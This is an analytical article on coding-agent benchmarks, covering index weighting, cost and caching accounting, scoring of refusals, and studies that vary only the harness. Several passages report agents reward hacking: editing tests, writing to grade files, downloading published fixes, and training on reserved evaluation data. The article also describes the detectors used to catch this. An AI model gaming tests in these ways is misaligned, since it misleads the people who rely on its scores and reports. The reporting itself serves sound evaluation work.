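Y's lead on FrontierCode amounts to about 26 tasks and X's lead on Terminal-Bench to about 20, but X ranks first in the index. Weighting each benchmark by its number of tasks would be no less arbitrary, since that number mostly depends on how many tasks the developers produced. A team that mainly changes existing projects would learn more from the FrontierCode score alone than from the index.

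Equal weighting also means that Terminal-Bench, the smallest benchmark, adds the most random error to the index. With scores near 50%, the standard error is up to 6.2 points on Terminal-Bench and about 4.4 points on each of the others. The standard error of the index is up to 2.9 points, and half of the variance comes from Terminal-Bench. Even when two agents attempt the same tasks, a lead of one or two points is weak evidence that one of them is better.

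### From tokens to dollars

The published cost is an average per attempt, and each benchmark again has equal weight. Artificial Analysis starts with the token counts that each model's provider reports. Some agents include reasoning tokens in their output count, so adding the two would count the reasoning twice. The company revised its counting for these agents in August 2026. Counting the reasoning only once gives them a lower cost. Provider counts work well for calculating cost but are less suitable for comparing token use, because each provider divides text into tokens differently.

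#### A typical cache rate

The cost per task depends heavily on how much of the input comes from the cache. Until November, Artificial Analysis based its cost figures on the caching it saw in the benchmark run. In July, the company warned that some providers spread repeated requests over machines that do not share a cache, which can raise the cost of an otherwise identical run.

In version 2.1, the company instead applies the model's typical cache rate, which it measures separately and keeps up to date. This favours agents that had bad luck with routing. It also favours harnesses that use the cache badly, because the rate is set per model, not per harness.

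Suppose one harness keeps the whole conversation and another deletes old tool outputs, which shortens the input but breaks the cache. Both produce 30,000 output tokens, and we reuse the invented prices from the earlier caching example ($3 for input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output, per million tokens).

| Harness | Input tokens | Share cached in the run | Cost at that share | Cost at a typical 90% |
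|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps everything | 2.55 million | 96% | $1.49 | $1.90 |
| Deletes old outputs | 1.5 million | 50% | $2.93 | $1.31 |

The second harness costs its user almost twice as much, yet it looks cheaper when the calculation assumes a typical cache rate. Yang and colleagues found that this kind of deletion is expensive when cached input is cheap. A typical rate is reasonable for comparing models, but a developer choosing between harnesses for the same model needs the cache rates from the actual runs.

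The company reports the cost recorded during the run, instead of using the typical rate, if it can't reconstruct the token counts from an agent's logs or if the model's price depends on prompt length. The costs in two neighbouring rows may therefore rest on different assumptions about caching.

#### Prices and missing data

The price of cache reads can make a large difference to a model's cost per task. Anthropic cut this price from $1 to $0.25 per million tokens when it released Claude Fable 5.1. Artificial Analysis (2026) estimated that the cut saved about $1.40 per task on its Intelligence Index, a separate set of tests for models, bringing Fable 5.1's cost from about $5.16 to $3.76 per task. The saving implies that the model read around 1.9 million cached tokens per task.

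The cost also includes cache writes if the provider charges for them. Anthropic already did, and OpenAI started with GPT-5.6 in July (Artificial Analysis, *GPT-5.6 benchmarks across Intelligence, Speed and Cost*, 2026). Counting the charge favours models from providers that don't have one, but leaving it out would understate what Anthropic and OpenAI models cost and hide part of the cost of a harness that keeps rewriting its context.

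All of these are pay-per-token prices, although Artificial Analysis notes that many people use coding agents through a subscription. A developer who pays $200 a month and completes 100 tasks spends $2 on each, whatever the listed token price. Token prices therefore favour models with cheap API access over agents whose developers offer generous subscriptions. Some models may not have a token price. Amplifying's *Coding Models Index* lists GLM-5.4 under Z.ai's subscription plan and notes that the public API was not yet available at launch.

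Artificial Analysis calculates costs from current prices, so a price cut can lower the cost of an old run. Between July and September, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol from $5 to $4 per million input tokens and from $30 to $20 per million output tokens.

If token or cost data are missing for an attempt, the company leaves that attempt out of the cost average. This is better than counting the attempt as free, but it still favours agents whose most expensive runs crash without leaving a log. If nine attempts cost $2 each and a tenth costs $20 but leaves no record, the published average would be $2 instead of $3.80, although the score would still include the tenth attempt.

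#### Costs outside the figure

Artificial Analysis describes its cost per task as an API cost, not the full cost of operating an agent. It excludes infrastructure, engineering, human supervision and verification. Verification can be a large expense, as Vibe Code Bench showed. On SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA alone, grading one agent takes up to 19,590 votes from GPT-6 Luna (1,306 criteria, three attempts, and five votes per criterion on each attempt), and none of these count towards the agent's cost.

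A cost per task that leaves out human review favours cheap agents that often fail, because someone has to check the failures too. If a developer earns $60 an hour and spends ten minutes on each result, review costs $10 per attempt, which is more than many agents cost to run.

### How refusals, errors and timeouts become zeros

An attempt scores zero if it ends in an error, runs out of time or stops because of a safety refusal. In SWE-Bench Pro V2, by contrast, an unfinished patch can still pass after a timeout. Gemini 3.8 Flash would have scored about ten points lower on that benchmark if timeouts had counted as zero.

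Safety refusals can affect scores because some tasks ask agents to find and exploit security vulnerabilities. If a provider's filter blocks an attempt, Artificial Analysis reruns it up to ten times and gives a zero only if every rerun also fails. If the model itself refuses and ends the attempt, the attempt scores zero.

Reruns favour providers with inconsistent filters. A filter that blocks half of all requests at random would block all eleven tries only 0.05% of the time, so the score would hardly change, even though a user would see about half their requests fail. By contrast, a model that itself refuses half the time would lose half its attempts.

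The company reports the share of attempts that were blocked, which limits how much blocking could have lowered the score. A blocked rate of 2% can lower the index by at most two points, and by less if the agent would have failed some of those attempts anyway. If an agent refused six of the 66 terminal tasks every time, its blocked rate on Terminal-Bench would be 9%, and its index score could be up to three points lower.

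Some agents avoid a score of zero by switching to another model, often a weaker one, when the main model or its provider refuses a task. Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt like any other. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5 with Claude Opus 4.8 as its fallback and found that the agent switched models in 2% of the tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of professional work. Anthropic says the switch happens in under 5% of sessions on average.

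A fallback rate of 2% could account for at most two points of a score, so the effect is usually small. But it favours agents that have a fallback over those that stop. The score also reflects two models together, so it describes a different configuration from the one a user gets with the fallback turned off.

Safety filters can also change after a test. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis noted on its chart that it had seen more safety filtering on one provider's service since running the benchmark. Users of that service might have had more refusals than the score reflected.

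### How reward hacking changes the score and the cost

Agents have internet access on FrontierCode-AA 2.0, and the tasks come from public projects, so the developers' own fix may be online. To detect copying, Artificial Analysis uses Cognition's scanner, which checks the record of each attempt against fixed rules. An attempt scores zero if the agent used the reference solution, opened the original pull request or downloaded the developers' code for the fix. Downloading from a mirror of the project is more ambiguous, so Claude Opus 5.5 reviews any passing attempt that did this and decides whether it should score zero.

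On Terminal-Bench 4.1, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 5 reviews every attempt that passes the tests. The reviewer reads the full record of the attempt alongside the task, the tests and the reference solution. It fails attempts in which the agent edited the tests, wrote to the file that holds the grade, obtained the answer from outside, or reported a result it never computed. Agents may install packages and read documentation. An agent also keeps its pass if it looks for the solution, finds nothing and then works out the answer itself.

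Artificial Analysis describes no similar review for SWE-Atlas-QnA-AA, whose dataset is public.

The two published rates are not comparable. FrontierCode gives an agent a zero just for opening the original pull request, while the Terminal-Bench reviewer considers whether the agent actually obtained the answer. The reviewer also reads every passing attempt, whereas on FrontierCode a model reviews only what the scanner has flagged. Agents' opportunities to find answers also differ, because Terminal-Bench's tasks and solutions are public and FrontierCode's tasks are private. An agent that behaved the same way on both could have a rate of 3% on one and 1% on the other.

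Comparing reward hacking rates within one benchmark also requires care, because the rate is a share of all attempts, not of passes. An agent that passes 20% of its attempts before the review and has a 2% hacking rate loses a tenth of its passes as invalid. An agent that passes 80% and has a 4% hacking rate loses only a twentieth, although its published hacking rate is twice as high.

Setting a pass to zero reduces accuracy, but the cost of the attempt still counts. Suppose an agent makes 198 attempts on Terminal-Bench at $5 each and passes 120. Its pass rate is 60.6% and its cost per success is $8.25. If the reviewer rejects 12 of the passes, the pass rate falls to 54.5%, the index falls by two points and the cost per success rises to $9.17. For a cost per task c, an initial pass rate p and a hacking rate r, the cost per success rises from c/p to c/(p − r).

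This correction can be too small because it removes the benefit of cheating from the agent's score but not from its cost. If the 12 rejected attempts cost only $1 each because the agent had downloaded the answers, they lower the average cost to $4.76 and the cost per success to $8.72.

### Eight versions in seven months

Artificial Analysis has changed the index almost every month since it released the first version.

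| Version | Start | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | May 2026 | SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and SWE-Atlas-QnA |
| 1.1 | June | DeepSWE in place of SWE-Bench-Pro-Hard-AA |
| 1.2 | July | All-or-nothing scoring for SWE-Atlas instead of partial credit |
| 1.3 | July | SWE-Atlas scoring closer to Scale AI's method |
| 1.4 | August | Terminal-Bench 2.1, with zeros for reward hacking |
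| 1.5 | September | Terminal-Bench 4.0 with harder tasks, DeepSWE 1.1, and Claude Opus 4.5 as the SWE-Atlas judge |
| 2.0 | October | FrontierCode 1.1 in place of DeepSWE, GPT-6 Luna as the SWE-Atlas judge, and reworded criteria |
| 2.1 | November | FrontierCode-AA 2.0, Terminal-Bench 4.1 and the typical cache rate |

SWE-Atlas is the only original component that remains, and the company has changed how it grades the answers four times.

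GPT-5.6 Sol's scores show how much these changes matter. At maximum reasoning effort in Codex, it led the index with 80 points on 9 July, according to Artificial Analysis. About two weeks later it shared first place with Claude Opus 5 at 67 points, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5*. By 9 September its score had fallen to 55.

The 13-point fall in July coincided with the change to all-or-nothing scoring on SWE-Atlas. Each component makes up a third of the index, so if nothing else changed, Sol's SWE-Atlas score must have fallen by about 39 points. A drop that large is plausible if Sol's answers met most of their criteria but rarely all of them.

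Harder terminal tasks probably explain most of the later fall in scores. In July, Artificial Analysis' *Opus 5* (2026) put Opus 5 at 89% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, roughly level with Sol. In September, Sol scored 37% on version 4.0.

The new tasks also changed the gaps between models. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 67 under version 1.4, behind Claude Fable 5.1. Willison quotes the company's original analysis, which put Astra two points above GPT-5.6 Sol at about the same cost. Under version 1.5, Astra tied with Fable 5.1 and led Sol by seven points, but cost about 15% more than Sol.

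Costs also depend on the tasks. On the company's Intelligence Index, Fable 5.1 at maximum effort cost $3.76 per task on 1 September, $7.63 on 9 September and $13.04 on 27 October. The index also changed during this period, and the cost rose mainly because the model had different tasks to do, not because the model itself had become much more expensive.

Scores and costs are therefore comparable only within one version, and the company can show progress over time only by testing old and new agents on the same tasks. When it moved from Terminal-Bench 4.0 to 4.1, it regraded saved work instead of rerunning the agents, so differences between an agent's two scores should come from the grading and not from luck in a new attempt. The new verifiers run the agent's code as an untrusted user in a separate process and accept some valid solutions that the old ones rejected. An attempt keeps its 4.0 score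 if the new verifier can't grade it, or if the score changed only because the verifier's results vary between runs.

### Scores and costs in autumn 2026

Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) gives scores and costs under version 1.5, from 9 September. The company published an exact cost only for Astra. The other costs are calculated from its rounded percentage comparisons with Astra. All four configurations used maximum reasoning effort, and newer models have since appeared.

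| Model and harness | Index | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, Codex | 62 | $7.09 | $11.44 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 with fallback, Claude Code | 62 | about $11.80 | about $19 |
| Claude Opus 5, Claude Code | 60 | about $10.10 | about $17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Codex | 55 | about $6.20 | about $11 |

All three components were pass or fail in that version, so dividing the cost by the score gives a cost per success for an equal mix of the three kinds of task. Astra and Sol have almost the same cost per success. Switching from Sol to Astra costs about $13 for each additional success. Fable 5.1 has the same score as Astra but costs roughly $4.70 more per task.

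Astra's lead over Sol depends heavily on the terminal tasks. Astra scored 56% on Terminal-Bench against Sol's 37%, and 62% against 54% on SWE-Atlas, but 68% against 72% on DeepSWE. The 19-point gap on Terminal-Bench adds 6.3 points to the difference in the index. If every task had the same weight, Astra's lead would be about six points instead of seven.

Astra cost about 15% more to run than Sol, even though it used a third as many tokens. Each kind of token cost 2.5 times as much for Astra, so with the same mix of tokens its bill would have been about 17% lower than Sol's. Most of the tokens it saved were probably cheap cached ones, which left a larger share of expensive output and uncached input.

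In more recent FrontierCode 2.0 results, from 27 October, Artificial Analysis (2026) put Claude Opus 5.5 first with 46%, followed by GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.5 at 42%. All of them ran in Stirrup, the company's own harness, so the scores do not apply directly to agents such as Claude Code or Codex. With only 132 tasks, the four-point lead could also be due to chance. Costs differ much more, at $10.04 per task for Opus 5.5, $6.24 for Astra and $0.96 for Terra. These are averages over the whole Intelligence Index, which includes physics problems and general knowledge questions, so the ratio for coding alone may differ.

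## One model in several harnesses and under several budgets

Artificial Analysis ran its October comparison in Stirrup, but developers are more likely to use the same models in a product such as Claude Code or Codex. In the second half of 2026, several research groups changed only the harness, and most found small differences in accuracy and much larger ones in cost. A change of harness can seem very important to accuracy, as it did when Claude Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench Hard nearly doubled in Claude Code.

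### The Shandong University experiment

*What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, Shandong University, 2026) compares Claude Code, OpenCode and mini-swe-agent. Mini-swe-agent gives the model only a terminal and never shortens the conversation. Claude Code and OpenCode add tools for reading and editing files, much longer instructions, and automatic compaction.

The first version of the paper covered five models, and a revision added DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and Claude Opus 5.5. Liu and Han used 492 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. All seven models attempted the 45 hardest, and four also attempted the other 447. The agents had no internet access because, in early runs that allowed it, DeepSeek and Qwen models downloaded the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts.

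#### The equivalence test

An ordinary significance test checks whether a difference is too large to be chance. If it finds nothing, the two harnesses may be equally good, or the experiment may be too small to tell them apart. An equivalence test starts from the opposite assumption, that the harnesses differ by at least some margin, and looks for evidence against it. In practice, Liu and Han calculated a 90% confidence interval for each difference in pass rate. If the whole interval lay between −5 and +5 points, they could rule out a larger difference in either direction. (The interval is 90% because the test checks each end separately at the 5% level.)

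The table shows the differences on the 447-task set in percentage points, with their intervals. A positive number means the harness named first did better.

| Model | Claude Code vs mini-swe-agent | Claude Code vs OpenCode | mini-swe-agent vs OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | −1.8 (−4.7 to 1.1) | 2.9 (−0.3 to 6.1) | 4.7 (1.6 to 7.8) |
| Qwen3.8-27B | −1.4 (−3.7 to 1.0) | 7.9 (4.8 to 10.9) | 9.2 (6.1 to 12.3) |
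| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 1.6 (0.0 to 3.2) | −0.2 (−1.8 to 1.4) | −1.8 (−3.2 to −0.4) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.0 (0.4 to 3.9) | 1.8 (0.2 to 3.5) | −0.3 (−1.7 to 1.2) |

Claude Code, the most elaborate harness, and mini-swe-agent, the simplest, were equivalent within five points on all four models. They differed by 0.2 points on average, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. The four comparisons that failed the equivalence test all involved OpenCode with a Qwen model.

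With Opus 5.5, Claude Code may well have a real lead of a point or two over mini-swe-agent and still count as equivalent, because a lead that small is within the five-point margin. The margin reflects the size of the experiment more than developers' needs. Liu and Han first set it at ten points and tightened it to five after the runs, because five points is roughly the smallest difference that 445 scored tasks can reliably detect.

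Harness vendors advertise smaller gains than that. Zhipu, the company behind the GLM models, claims 2.4 points over Claude Code for its own harness, ZCode. If two runs disagree on a share d of the tasks, detecting a true difference δ four times in five takes about

7.85 × d / δ²

tasks. With the 14% disagreement that Liu and Han found between harnesses, a 2.4-point gain would take about 1,900 tasks, nearly four times as many as SWE-bench Verified contains.

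#### A new harness or just another run

Liu and Han compared pairs of runs on the 45 hardest tasks and counted how many outcomes changed from pass to fail or the reverse. When they reran the same configuration, a median of 13% of outcomes changed, or six tasks. The median was also 13% when they changed the harness. Changing the model altered 26% of the outcomes.

These rates count changes in either direction, so they can't show on their own that the harness has no effect. If six outcomes out of 45 change, the two pass rates could be equal or 13 points apart. Liu and Han therefore checked whether a harness that won a task would win it again. In 12 cases with the Qwen models, two harnesses got different results on a task in both runs. The same harness won twice in five of these cases, and the winner changed in the other seven, about what chance would produce.

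The hard set is also so small that a true difference of 13 points would reach statistical significance only about half the time. The larger set is therefore better evidence that most harness effects are modest.

OpenCode's limit of 32,000 tokens per response is a likely cause of its poor result with Qwen3.8-27B. In 34 attempts, the model hit that limit and OpenCode ended the attempt. All but one of these attempts failed, most without any change to the code. With Claude Code, the model hit a limit in 52 attempts, but the harness prompted it to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit to 131,000 tokens on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146. That gain is consistent with this explanation but not statistically significant (p = 0.076).

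With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, OpenCode beat mini-swe-agent by 14 points over two runs on the small set of hard tasks. This was the largest difference in 21 comparisons on that set, so luck probably inflated it. On the larger set, the lead was under two points. A single run of that model on the larger set could have been equally misleading. In the first run, all three harnesses were within 0.2 points of each other. In the second, mini-swe-agent was behind OpenCode by a statistically significant 3.4 points, but the difference was no longer significant when Liu and Han combined the two runs.

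Some earlier studies found much bigger differences between harnesses. Liu and Han cite a spread of 27.4 points among five harnesses in *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026). But a harness can score poorly because of its adapter, the code that connects it to the benchmark. One of the five scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter and 73.4% with a complete one. *A coding agent's harness can triple its cost* (Dickson, 2026) describes a Berkeley study, HarnessTax, that agrees with the Shandong results. HarnessTax ran seven models in Claude Code, Codex and the small open-source harness Pi, three times per task, and changing the harness moved pass rates by only a few points.

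### A paired comparison on SWE-Bench Pro V2

Dan and colleagues ran three open-weight models in three harnesses on all 642 tasks of SWE-Bench Pro V2, their repaired set of changes to real projects.

| Model | mini-swe-agent | Pi | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 95.6% | 96.6% | 96.4% |
| Kimi K3 | 97.5% | 96.0% | 97.7% |
| Inkling | 89.9% | 84.1% | 91.6% |

Each comparison between two harnesses used only the tasks on which their outcomes differed. GLM-5.3 solved 15 tasks in mini-swe-agent that it failed in Pi, and 21 in Pi that it failed in mini-swe-agent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Of the six comparisons for GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, only Kimi K3's 1.7-point gap between OpenCode and Pi was statistically significant. Inkling did clearly worse in Pi.

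Dan and colleagues calculate that the task accounts for 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model for 2.7% and the harness for 0.3%. The choice of harness can still matter, because pass-or-fail results vary so much that even a useful difference explains little of the variation. Averaged over the three models, Pi solved 92.2% of the tasks and OpenCode 95.2%, so OpenCode's failure rate was more than a third lower. Scores this close to 100% also leave little room for a good harness to improve results.

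Token use varied more, though not for every model. Kimi K3 used 2.6 million tokens per solved task in mini-swe-agent and 1.3 million in Pi. GLM-5.3 used between 3.5 and 3.7 million in all three harnesses.

### Three tasks out of 17 in Zero2Repo

The harness seems to matter much more in the results of *Zero2Repo* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, October 2026). Each agent gets a product description, a list of required commands and functions, and an empty directory, and has two hours to build the whole program. The 17 tasks come from real open-source projects, including a YAML parser and a tool for handling large files in Git. A task counts as solved only if the program passes every hidden test. Each configuration attempted each task once at high reasoning effort, and four models ran in two harnesses.

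| Model | Harness | Solved | Cost per task | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Codex | 15 | $4.74 | $5.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenCode | 12 | $4.76 | $6.74 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenCode | 14 | $11.51 | $13.98 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Claude Code | 11 | $10.49 | $16.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Claude Code | 10 | $3.44 | $5.85 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | OpenCode | 9 | $4.18 | $7.90 |
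| GPT-6 Sol | Codex | 9 | $0.97 | $1.83 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenCode | 6 | $0.89 | $2.51 |

Claude Opus 5.5 solved 82% of the tasks in OpenCode and 65% in Claude Code. The two runs disagreed on only three tasks, all of which OpenCode won. If each disagreement were a coin toss, all three would go the same way with probability

2 × (1/2)³ = 0.25.

A result that chance would produce one time in four is no evidence that OpenCode is better. With one run on 17 tasks, a harness would need to lead by at least six tasks, or 35 percentage points, to reach the usual 5% threshold, and six would be enough only if the other harness solved no task that the leader failed (2 × (1/2)⁶ ≈ 0.03).

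The scoring rule makes such swings likely. Both Opus runs failed the YAML parser task despite passing 505 of its 507 tests. On the three tasks where the two runs had different outcomes, the Claude Code run passed 97.1%, 99.4% and 99.4% of the tests. Averaged over all 17 tasks, Opus passed 99.6% of the tests in OpenCode and 99.5% in Claude Code, a gap of 0.1 percentage points, compared with 18 points in solved tasks.

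A customer may have good reason to reject a program that breaks one rule, so all-or-nothing grading is defensible here. But it also makes the results depend more on luck. If an agent has a 99.9% chance of passing each test and the tests are independent, it passes all 507 only 60% of the time. A benchmark graded this way needs repeated runs, which Yang and colleagues plan to add.

The results for Codex are more suggestive of an advantage. Across the two GPT models, Codex won seven of the eight tasks on which its result differed from OpenCode's (p ≈ 0.07). However, this comparison was singled out after all the results were known, and Claude Code had no similar advantage with the Claude models, winning two of six.

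### How much identical runs vary

*Identical Runs, Different Results* shows how many runs a comparison can require. An agent has to improve the predictions of a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score is the chance that the program ranks a late flight above one that left on time, measured on flights the agent never sees. The original program scores 0.715.

The researchers ran three agents with two models each, 52 times per pairing. The pairings' average scores differed by at most 0.0095, while the scores within a typical pairing had a standard deviation of 0.0107. When the researchers compared two agents on the same model by averaging three runs of each, the weaker agent scored higher in 28% to 44% of the possible selections of runs.

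They estimate the number of runs needed for each agent as

16 × (standard deviation / difference)².

This gives over 110 runs of each agent for the widest difference between two agents on GLM-5.3 Flash, and 39 on the larger GLM-5.3. These numbers apply to one machine-learning task and don't carry over directly to a benchmark with hundreds of tasks, where much of the luck averages out. They are more relevant to a team that tries two agents a few times on one job of its own.

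Such a team may gain more from repeated attempts than from finding the better agent. Keeping the best of three attempts improved the typical score by 0.0081, almost as much as the 0.0091 gained by switching from GLM-5.3 Flash to GLM-5.3. It would first have to check the attempts for cheating, because the seven highest scores all came from runs that broke the rules, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation.

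### Where the extra money goes

In the Shandong experiment, the cost of each attempt was calculated from its own token counts. The table gives average costs per attempt, in yuan for the Chinese models and dollars for Opus.

| Model and tasks | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard set | ¥1.95 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.54 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash, hard set | ¥0.98 | ¥1.02 | ¥0.66 |
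| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, larger set | ¥0.143 | ¥0.148 | ¥0.147 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, hard set | $0.42 | $0.39 | $0.39 |

The harness barely affects the cost for some models, but GLM-5.3-Flash cost more than three times as much to run in Claude Code as in OpenCode. It succeeded in 41 of 90 attempts in Claude Code and 36 in OpenCode, a difference that could be due to chance. If the difference is real, the five additional successes cost about ¥25 each, compared with ¥1.36 per success in OpenCode.

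Liu and Han traced the GLM bill to the number of steps, the fixed instructions and tool descriptions that the harness sends at every step, and the conversation that builds up.

| GLM-5.3-Flash, hard set | Claude Code | mini-swe-agent | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps per attempt | 88 | 80 | 55 |
| Fixed text per step (tokens) | 16,581 | 829 | 7,025 |
| Total input per step (tokens) | 75,286 | 45,897 | 35,039 |
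| Total input per attempt (tokens) | 6.6 million | 3.7 million | 1.9 million |

Across 88 steps, Claude Code's fixed text adds up to about 1.5 million tokens, nearly half of its token gap with mini-swe-agent. Most of the rest is conversation. Claude Code appears to send the model's earlier reasoning back to it at every step, though Liu and Han only infer this from the token counts.

Short instructions don't necessarily make a harness cheap to run. With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, mini-swe-agent took 141 steps, compared with 104 for Claude Code, and used the most tokens of any harness because its conversation kept growing. New releases can also cost more without performing much better. With Claude Opus 5, a year-old version of Claude Code solved 34 of the hard tasks at $0.73 per attempt, while the current version solved 35 or 36 at about $1.65. The current version costs more mainly because it turns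 on extended thinking by default.

Token counts can exaggerate these differences. In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026), Vats and Golev tested two models in three open-source harnesses on 50 terminal tasks. Pass rates differed by at most eight points, but OpenCode used about 40 times as many tokens per solved task as Goose. Vats and Golev think part of the gap may come from how each harness counts tokens. Caching would also narrow the gap in dollars, but it isn't always effective. In the flight-delay study, the same job at list prices cost $0.08 in Pi and $1.86 in Claude Code on one provider's service, largely because the provider supplied so little of Claude Code's input from its cache.

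#### Repeated work

Agents also spend money on things they have already done. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Mitigating Cost-Inefficient Behaviors in Coding Agents*, examined 1,200 runs on SWE-bench Verified and looked for three habits:

- reading code that an earlier step had already returned in full;
- writing a new script almost identical to an earlier one;
- running the same test again with no change to the code.

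Together these habits accounted for 6.9% of the cost in Claude Code and 21% to 23% in mini-swe-agent, depending on the model. About half of Claude Code's repeated reading happens because it sends a helper agent to explore the project. The helper returns only a summary, so the main agent has to open the same files again. In mini-swe-agent, the model edits files through terminal commands that give little feedback, and it often rereads the code to see whether an edit worked.

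Hu and colleagues then wrote seven short, general instructions to add to the prompt, such as reusing scripts and rerunning a test only when something has changed. On 200 new tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.6, the instructions reduced the cost per task from about $0.64 to $0.37 in mini-swe-agent and from $0.55 to $0.47 in Claude Code, making mini-swe-agent the cheaper harness. Pass rates changed by 1.5 points or less. The saving was larger than the direct cost of the three habits because each avoided output was also absent from all later requests.

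A tool that reduces repeated reading can still raise the cost of a task. CodeGraph lets an agent look up functions and their connections without reading whole files. It cut Claude Code's repeated reading by over 75%, but the cost per task rose by 8% on one benchmark and 12% on another. CodeGraph's answers were 8 to 17 times as long as those from other searches, and the main model took over work that a cheaper helper model had done before.

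#### Wording that creates work

Users can cause waste too. In *Prompt-Induced Waste in Coding Agents*, Weinberger and Hozez (2026) of the company PointFive changed only the wording of the request on 24 small coding tasks. When asked to develop several approaches, compare them and implement the best, six open-weight models used 2.4 to 7.4 times as many reasoning tokens as with the plain request. The agents succeeded in 95.2% of these runs, compared with 96.5% for the plain request. Repeating the task description word for word added almost nothing to the cost, so the extra work came from what the prompt asked for, not its length.

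Requests for complete certainty made agents recheck facts they had already established. Runs with the most redundant checking cost 18 times as much as runs with none and succeeded no more often. That ratio compares different runs after the fact, so it doesn't show that wording alone multiplies the cost by 18. Telling agents to stop early can also make them miss requirements. On one task with an ambiguous description, agents with that instruction failed three times out of five because they skipped a file that contained the requirements, while agents without the instruction never failed.

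Weinberger and Hozez also found that Claude Code cost 5 to 30 times as much per success as Pi, a far bigger gap than in the Shandong experiment. The small tasks probably explain much of this, because a long set of fixed instructions accounts for most of the cost when there is little other text. Those instructions may account for a smaller share in real work, which tends to involve longer runs. *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reports that real-world runs take two to three times as many tokens and turns as runs on common coding benchmarks.

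A harness's default settings also affect cost. In DeepSeek's harness, which turns on heavy reasoning for every request, automatic control of reasoning effort cut the cost of Claude Sonnet 5 by about 75%, from $0.28 to $0.07 per run. In Claude Code, the same control saved only 19%. Every run in DeepSeek's harness succeeded with or without the control, so these tasks were too easy to show whether less reasoning reduces accuracy.

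### When a budget starts to matter

Harnesses that look equally accurate with plenty of resources can differ widely under a tight limit. Liu and Han took finished runs of DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, in which all three harnesses had passed about 83% of the tasks, and counted an attempt as failed if it had used more than about 7,900 output tokens. Claude Code's pass rate fell to 53.5%, OpenCode's to 49.2% and mini-swe-agent's to 33.7%. The harnesses that used fewer output tokens had higher pass rates under the limit. An agent told its limit in advance might have worked differently, so these results are a rough guide to real performance under a budget.

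*Same Model, Different Harness* (Lewis, 2026) compared two versions of a harness using the same model, with a context window of 20,480 tokens and a limit of 480 seconds per task. One version kept the whole conversation in order. The other shortened old tool results and intervened when the agent repeated itself. The first version solved 43 of 169 tasks, and the second solved 72. This effect is much larger than any in the Shandong experiment, where the models had far looser limits.

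### How SWE-Effi scores accuracy under a limit

*SWE-Effi* (Fan, Vasilevski and colleagues, 2025) combines accuracy and resource use in one number, the area under a curve that shows what share of tasks an agent has solved within each possible budget. It measures this area up to fixed caps of 2 million tokens, $1, 30 minutes of model time and 30 minutes of local computing time per task.

A task that an agent solves for amount r raises the curve from r up to the cap B. For N tasks, the score is therefore

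score = (1/N) × the sum of (1 − r/B) over all tasks solved within the cap.

With a $1 cap, a task solved for 25 cents counts as 0.75 of a success. The cap strongly affects the ranking. Suppose one agent solves 50% of the tasks at $0.80 each, and another solves 15% at $0.10 each. With a $1 cap they score 10% and 13.5%, so the agent that solves far fewer tasks ranks higher. With a $5 cap they score 42% and 14.7%, and the order reverses.

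A failed attempt scores zero regardless of its cost, so an agent that gives up after spending five cents gets the same score for that task as one that spends a dollar before failing. Cost per success does differ between the two, because it includes the money spent on failed attempts.

Fan and colleagues tested five harnesses with three models on 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified. These are four of the results for Qwen3-32B.

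| Harness | Solved | Token score | Money score | Model-time score | Computing-time score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agentless | 48% | 46.7% | 47.1% | 29.9% | 30.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 38% | 37.1% | 37.0% | 33.1% | 37.9% |
| OpenHands | 34% | 22.7% | 26.3% | 30.7% | 32.7% |
| SWE-agent | 28% | 21.8% | 21.7% | 19.7% | 27.7% |

Agentless follows a fixed procedure in which it locates the relevant code, writes several candidate patches and uses tests to pick one. This takes few tokens but a lot of time, so Agentless leads on tokens and money but falls behind AutoCodeRover and OpenHands on time. The researchers turned off parallel processing, so a user who let Agentless work on several patches at once would wait less time than the researchers measured.

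To remove differences between providers' servers, they estimated the time for each model call with a formula fitted to 515,041 logged calls:

seconds = 1.457 + 0.00004266 × input tokens + 0.004999 × output tokens.

An output token takes about 117 times as long as an input token, so an agent that reads a lot and writes little can be expensive but quick. The published average times seem to count the fixed 1.457 seconds per call only once per task. For Agentless with Qwen3-32B, which made 83 calls, counting it for every call raises the average from 209 seconds to about 330.

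The most wasteful pairing was SWE-agent with GPT-4o-mini. It solved 10% of the tasks, averaged 181 calls and 8.1 million input tokens per task, and used over four times as much on failures as on successes. With Qwen3-32B, the same harness averaged 36 calls. All these models are now obsolete, and a sample of 50 tasks has a standard error of up to seven percentage points. The table is therefore stronger evidence that the choice of budget can change how agents rank than that any one harness was best.

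### Step limits, dollar limits and time limits

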